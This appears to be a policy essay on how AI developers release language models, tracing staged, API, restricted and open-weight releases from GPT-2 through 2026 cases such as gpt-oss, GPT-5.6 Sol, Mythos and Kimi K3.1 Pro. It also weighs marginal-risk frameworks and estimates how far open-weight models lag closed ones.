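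The cost of training limited access to GPT-3 only because OpenAI also withheld the weights. If OpenAI had published them, nobody would have needed to train a copy, and running one was fairly cheap for people with the right skills. Rethink Priorities estimates that generating 150 million words with BLOOM cost about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Because OpenAI withheld the weights, for about two years most people who wanted a model this capable had to accept some company's rules.

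The API-only release did much less to slow OpenAI's strongest competitors. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers they needed and lacked only the insight that such large models would be so useful, which they got from the paper. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's publications, another group would have taken about six more months to make the discovery (plausibly one to 18). These are rough judgments based on a few cases, but they suggest that OpenAI published the information most valuable to its main rivals, who didn't need the weights it withheld.

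Some OpenAI staff had tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. They delayed the paper for months, and one told Shevlane that they had wanted to release "a really big, dull paper." But the API drew attention to the model anyway. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of July 19, 2020, nearly two months after the paper, as early users posted examples online. The most popular posts on Twitter showed the model writing working code. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free training software.

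Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that GPT-3 and the API had led to "somewhat of a competitive spirit around large language models." He thought OpenAI had not predicted this, though it could have. In March 2026 he added that he no longer held many of the opinions in the post, without saying whether this was one of them. The search figures support him on public attention, but we can't tell from them whether DeepMind was responding to the API or to the paper. Some of the companies that followed OpenAI also copied its caution. Cohere and AI21 sold access to similar models through APIs with very similar rules, and in AI21's terms of use several mentions of its own name linked to OpenAI's charter.

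## Did the idea of many release options hold up?

Seven months after Sastry's commentary, Liang and colleagues took up its idea of a "design space" and proposed four questions for mapping it: what to release, to whom, when and how. They considered only access for researchers and set aside products for the public.

### Four questions about a release

Under "what," Liang and colleagues separate the means of using an existing model from the means of building a new one. A researcher can use a model by asking the developer to run a test, sending requests to an API or getting the weights. Papers, training code, training data and computing power help people build a new one. A detailed enough paper can therefore be as useful to a wealthy group as a full release, though in practice papers leave out a lot. OpenAI's main rivals probably gained more from the GPT-3 paper than they would have from the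 weights.

Liang and colleagues also describe an option between an API and a download, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and researchers work on them there. This would address much of the complaint that outsiders could not look inside GPT-3, and researchers would not have to pay for hardware.

For "to whom," they describe three groups: colleagues the developer trusts, people who apply after a public call, and everyone else. "When" depends on how the model does in safety tests and on outside conditions, such as which other models exist. They want a developer to set conditions for each time it widens access, such as a minimum study period and a safety standard the model must meet. OpenAI set no such standard for GPT-2 in August 2019, when it said only that bad news might change its plans. "How" covers what happens after release. Users should be able to report faults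 publicly, and the developer should tell them when it changes or withdraws a model.

By 2026 the answers had changed. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, and said that at the US government's request it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners." The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners and that they used the model through an Amazon cloud service. The Next Web (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved the customers one at a time. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave July 9 as the date for the wide release.

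| Question | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (from 2020) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Weights of four versions | Use through an API, and a paper | Use through a cloud service |
| To whom? | The public, with early access for research partners | Approved applicants, then anyone in a supported country | About 20 partners, then the public |
| When? | Smallest version first, over nine months | After 17 months, OpenAI ended the waitlist | After a preview of about two weeks |
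| How? | OpenAI could not withdraw a version | OpenAI monitored use and could close accounts | OpenAI kept testing with partners, and the government approved each one |

In 2019 OpenAI first gave everyone a weak version of GPT-2 and widened access from there, whereas with Sol in 2026 it started by giving a few customers the full model.

Liang and colleagues doubted that developers should answer these questions alone, and proposed a review board for research access. A developer would announce which models were available. A researcher would submit two or three pages on the purpose of the work, the access it needed and its possible harms. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer would make the final decision and, if it approved, provide what the researcher needed.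 Norms would develop from many such decisions about particular people, models and purposes.

This board is weaker than the one in the Stanford report of 2021, which called for someone other than the developer to choose who got early access. Here the developer could overrule the board, though others would know. Liang and colleagues feared that a board without developers would lose touch with reality and get little done. But a developer that disliked outside scrutiny could stay away. Nine months later, the field still had no standards body for release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

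### From closed to open by degrees

Irene Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 before moving to the AI company Hugging Face. The 2023 paper arranges releases on a scale of six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access over time.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a website or app.
4. API: people can also connect their own programs to it, and sometimes fine-tune it.
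5. Downloadable: people can get the weights.
6. Fully open: people can also get the training data, the code and everything else.

Outsiders can examine more of a model released near the open end, but its developer has less control over it. Solaiman found that after GPT-2, large companies moved toward the closed end, while models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end.

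The scale is easy to remember, and Lambert (2026) still cited it in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, to show that openness is a spectrum. But the second level, "staged," doesn't belong with the other five, because it describes how access changes rather than what outsiders can get. Solaiman lists GPT-2 as staged because OpenAI first released it that way, but notes that it might now count as downloadable. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking "what" and "when" separately. Almost no releases reach the top level, either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the full account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

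Being able to download a model is also different from being able to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, call the first availability and the second access, and sort the obstacles to access into three groups. Resourcing is mainly the cost of computers. Technical usability includes whether the model has a simple interface. Utility is whether the model does what someone needs, for instance in the right language.

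Their example of resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Stored at lower precision, it takes up 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without the rest of the server. At its original precision, the chips it needs cost about $300,000. Anyone could send a million tokens to GPT-4, a closed model, for $10. For a student with a laptop, the closed model was easier to use than the open one, unless the student rented computers or paid another company to host Llama.

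Solaiman and colleagues point out that a friendly interface also helps malicious people with few technical skills, whether or not the weights are public. Clark had already concluded this from GPT-2, whose predicted misuses spread only when simple interfaces became available.

### Why publishing weights is still a sharp boundary

Kapoor and colleagues analyze only whether a model's weights are widely available, because a developer cannot recall published copies. A range of release options can contain a sharp boundary like this. A developer can gradually expand API access from ten people to ten million and still be able to cut them off, but it loses that power once they have their own copies of the weights.

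Limiting who may download the weights doesn't restore much of that power. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that someone leaked them after 12 days. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. Researchers can instead study the weights on the developer's own computers without getting a copy. So the boundary depends on who holds a copy, and a developer can allow quite deep research without crossing it.

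The objection is correct, but the other options still matter. Almost everything OpenAI did with GPT-3 after June 2020, from screening customers to opening sign-up, happened on the closed side of the boundary. Some actions on that side are also irreversible, such as publishing the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI could not take back.

An irreversible release may also be harmless. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much risk open weights add to what closed models, web searches and other existing tools already make possible, which they call marginal risk. Their method has six steps:

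1. Say who might do what harm, and how.
2. Establish how common that harm is without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people from it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could deal with the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried their framework for assessing marginal risk on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for finding security flaws, because software for this existed long before these models, defenders could use it too, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill produce large numbers of them on an ordinary laptop or phone, and victims had already suffered. Kapoor and colleagues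 also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the framework's steps.

These judgments applied to early 2024. In the one on security flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not shift the balance toward attackers. They expected others to repeat the analysis as models improved. They also said the analysis could not settle a release decision by itself, because it leaves out the benefits of publishing a model and dangers nobody has thought of.

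The method has another problem when companies use it one after another. If each publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last public one, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total increase after ten releases may be large. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned in 2019 about fields that advance in steps too small for anyone to identify the dangerous one.

### What "staged release" came to mean

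An undated forum post, *Staged release*, says the term has become vaguer since GPT-2. Companies now offer most leading models only through an API, where the post says the term might mean offering a weaker version first, admitting only a few users at first, or temporarily switching off some features, such as fine-tuning.

The complaint is fair, because a company learns different things from each of these measures. Releasing a weaker version may not show what the full model can do. OpenAI found, for example, that detectors trained on small versions of GPT-2 did worse on larger ones. A few trusted users can test the full model, but they are unlikely to use it the way criminals would. Switching off fine-tuning prevents one kind of misuse, but the company learns nothing about that misuse by doing so.

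The post also questions whether staging does much good for closed models, because most new models improve only a little on the last, and a company that tested its models thoroughly and monitored their use would hardly need stages. But it adds that no company yet seemed to do all of this well, and that staging would matter more once a small improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible. One reader commented that staging also means not publishing the weights immediately. This part of the 2019 meaning is the most worth keeping, since a company can correct mistakes made during an API stage.

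### Release decisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI resumed publishing language model weights in August 2025, with gpt-oss. Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers trained one copy on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests, then compared the results with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This is close to the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues wanted, and a better test than examining the model as published. It still depends on OpenAI's staff being as good at misusing the model as a future attacker.

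With its strongest models, the industry moved the other way, toward restricted access. Anthropic described Claude Mythos in a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) on April 7, 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but did not offer the model to the public. On April 16, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Only "qualified customers" in a "trusted access program" could use it at first, according to a Time article by Nikita Ostrovsky quoted in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (Currier, 2026). OpenAI had suggested something similar for researchers after GPT-2.

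In September OpenAI gave different users different levels of access to the same model. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full hacking abilities. Astra has no single place on Solaiman's scale because those testers can use abilities that other users can't.

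In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and the model returned the next day. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, adds that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen Fable 5's filters against hacking, and that Mythos 5 came back only for some American organizations, through a security coalition called Project Glasswing.

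This clearly demonstrates the boundary that Kapoor and colleagues describe, since no order could have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. It also supports Shevlane's argument that a government can control an API more easily than published weights. But the order was aimed at foreigners and cut off Americans too. Withdrawing a model can also affect people who weren't the target, and the power to do so creates a risk for everyone who builds on a model that can be withdrawn.

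The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol came two weeks later. OpenAI had stressed the model's gains in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). It complied with the restriction but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. An outside body was now helping to decide who got a model, as Liang and colleagues had wanted, and unlike their board it could refuse. But it had little of the openness they asked for. *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarizes a TechCrunch article, to which CSET contributed, about the lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves models.

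The Chinese company Moonshot AI took another approach, changing the model before publishing the weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on October 23, 2026, for use in apps and through an API, and promised the weights by November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model getting better at breaking into software as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later phase, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

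Moonshot then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal could exploit 90.5 percent of them within three attempts, and the version for release could exploit 81 percent. Maier credits Moonshot with publishing a rare before-and-after comparison, but points out that 81 percent is still high for a model anyone can download and that outsiders can't check an internal test. The figure also applies only to the model as released. An attacker could train it on security material again, and OpenAI's method with gpt-oss would show how much of its ability that restored.

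Moonshot's stated aim was a modest one. It did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). By this standard, Moonshot could publish a dangerous model as long as a more dangerous one was already on sale. The standard measures marginal risk against closed models, but it leaves out the fact, emphasized by Kapoor and colleagues, that the seller of a closed model can watch for hackers and cut them off.

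### How much time withholding buys

If open-weight models soon match any closed one, keeping weights private only delays misuse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay with an index of benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

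The 93-day gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterward. It will shrink again with the next strong open-weight release. The average gap is a better guide to what a company can expect, and Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some open-weight models may have been trained on the public questions or similar ones. Most of the restrictions in 2026 concerned hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months. That analysis came out before Kimi's weights did, so the gap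 may have narrowed since.

Withholding weights therefore seems to delay the release of an equivalent open model by two to ten months, and the best single estimate for general ability is about four. Copies of GPT-2 took four to seven months and copies of GPT-3 took almost two years, so the delay is roughly back to where it was in 2019. The comparison is loose, because the earlier figures are for copies of one model and the recent ones are for any model with an equal score.

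A company can extend the delay by restricting who can use a model as well as withholding its weights. Raschka starts counting when the public can use a closed model, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company gives a model only to selected defenders for three months, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the public release, those defenders will have had the model for seven months. Rivals may catch up sooner, since they don't have to wait for the public release to start work.

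Hardware is another obstacle for some attackers. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 of the chips that Solaiman and colleagues priced at $25,000 each, for a total of $875,000. A criminal gang or a government could rent the chips, but an amateur would probably have to use a hosting company, which can see who its customers are.

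In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) thinks a delay of a few months is a poor reason to restrict closed models. Attackers can already use open-weight models unmonitored and train them to hack better, so limits on closed models mostly hurt defenders. Saxe would give defenders wide, monitored access to the best closed models and have American companies publish more weights too. The first proposal is better supported than the second. Defenders outnumber attackers, as Saxe says, and a monitored service can cut off abusers. But some attackers use closed models, including the state-linked hackers OpenAI and Microsoft caught, and publishing equally strong weights would let them continue unobserved.

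The value of a few months depends on what defenders do with them. Project Glasswing gives some organizations a strong model early, but a hospital or small company outside the coalition gains only if those organizations fix software that it also uses. Moonshot uses this to argue for open weights, which let more organizations inspect their own systems, including old ones that rarely get a security review.
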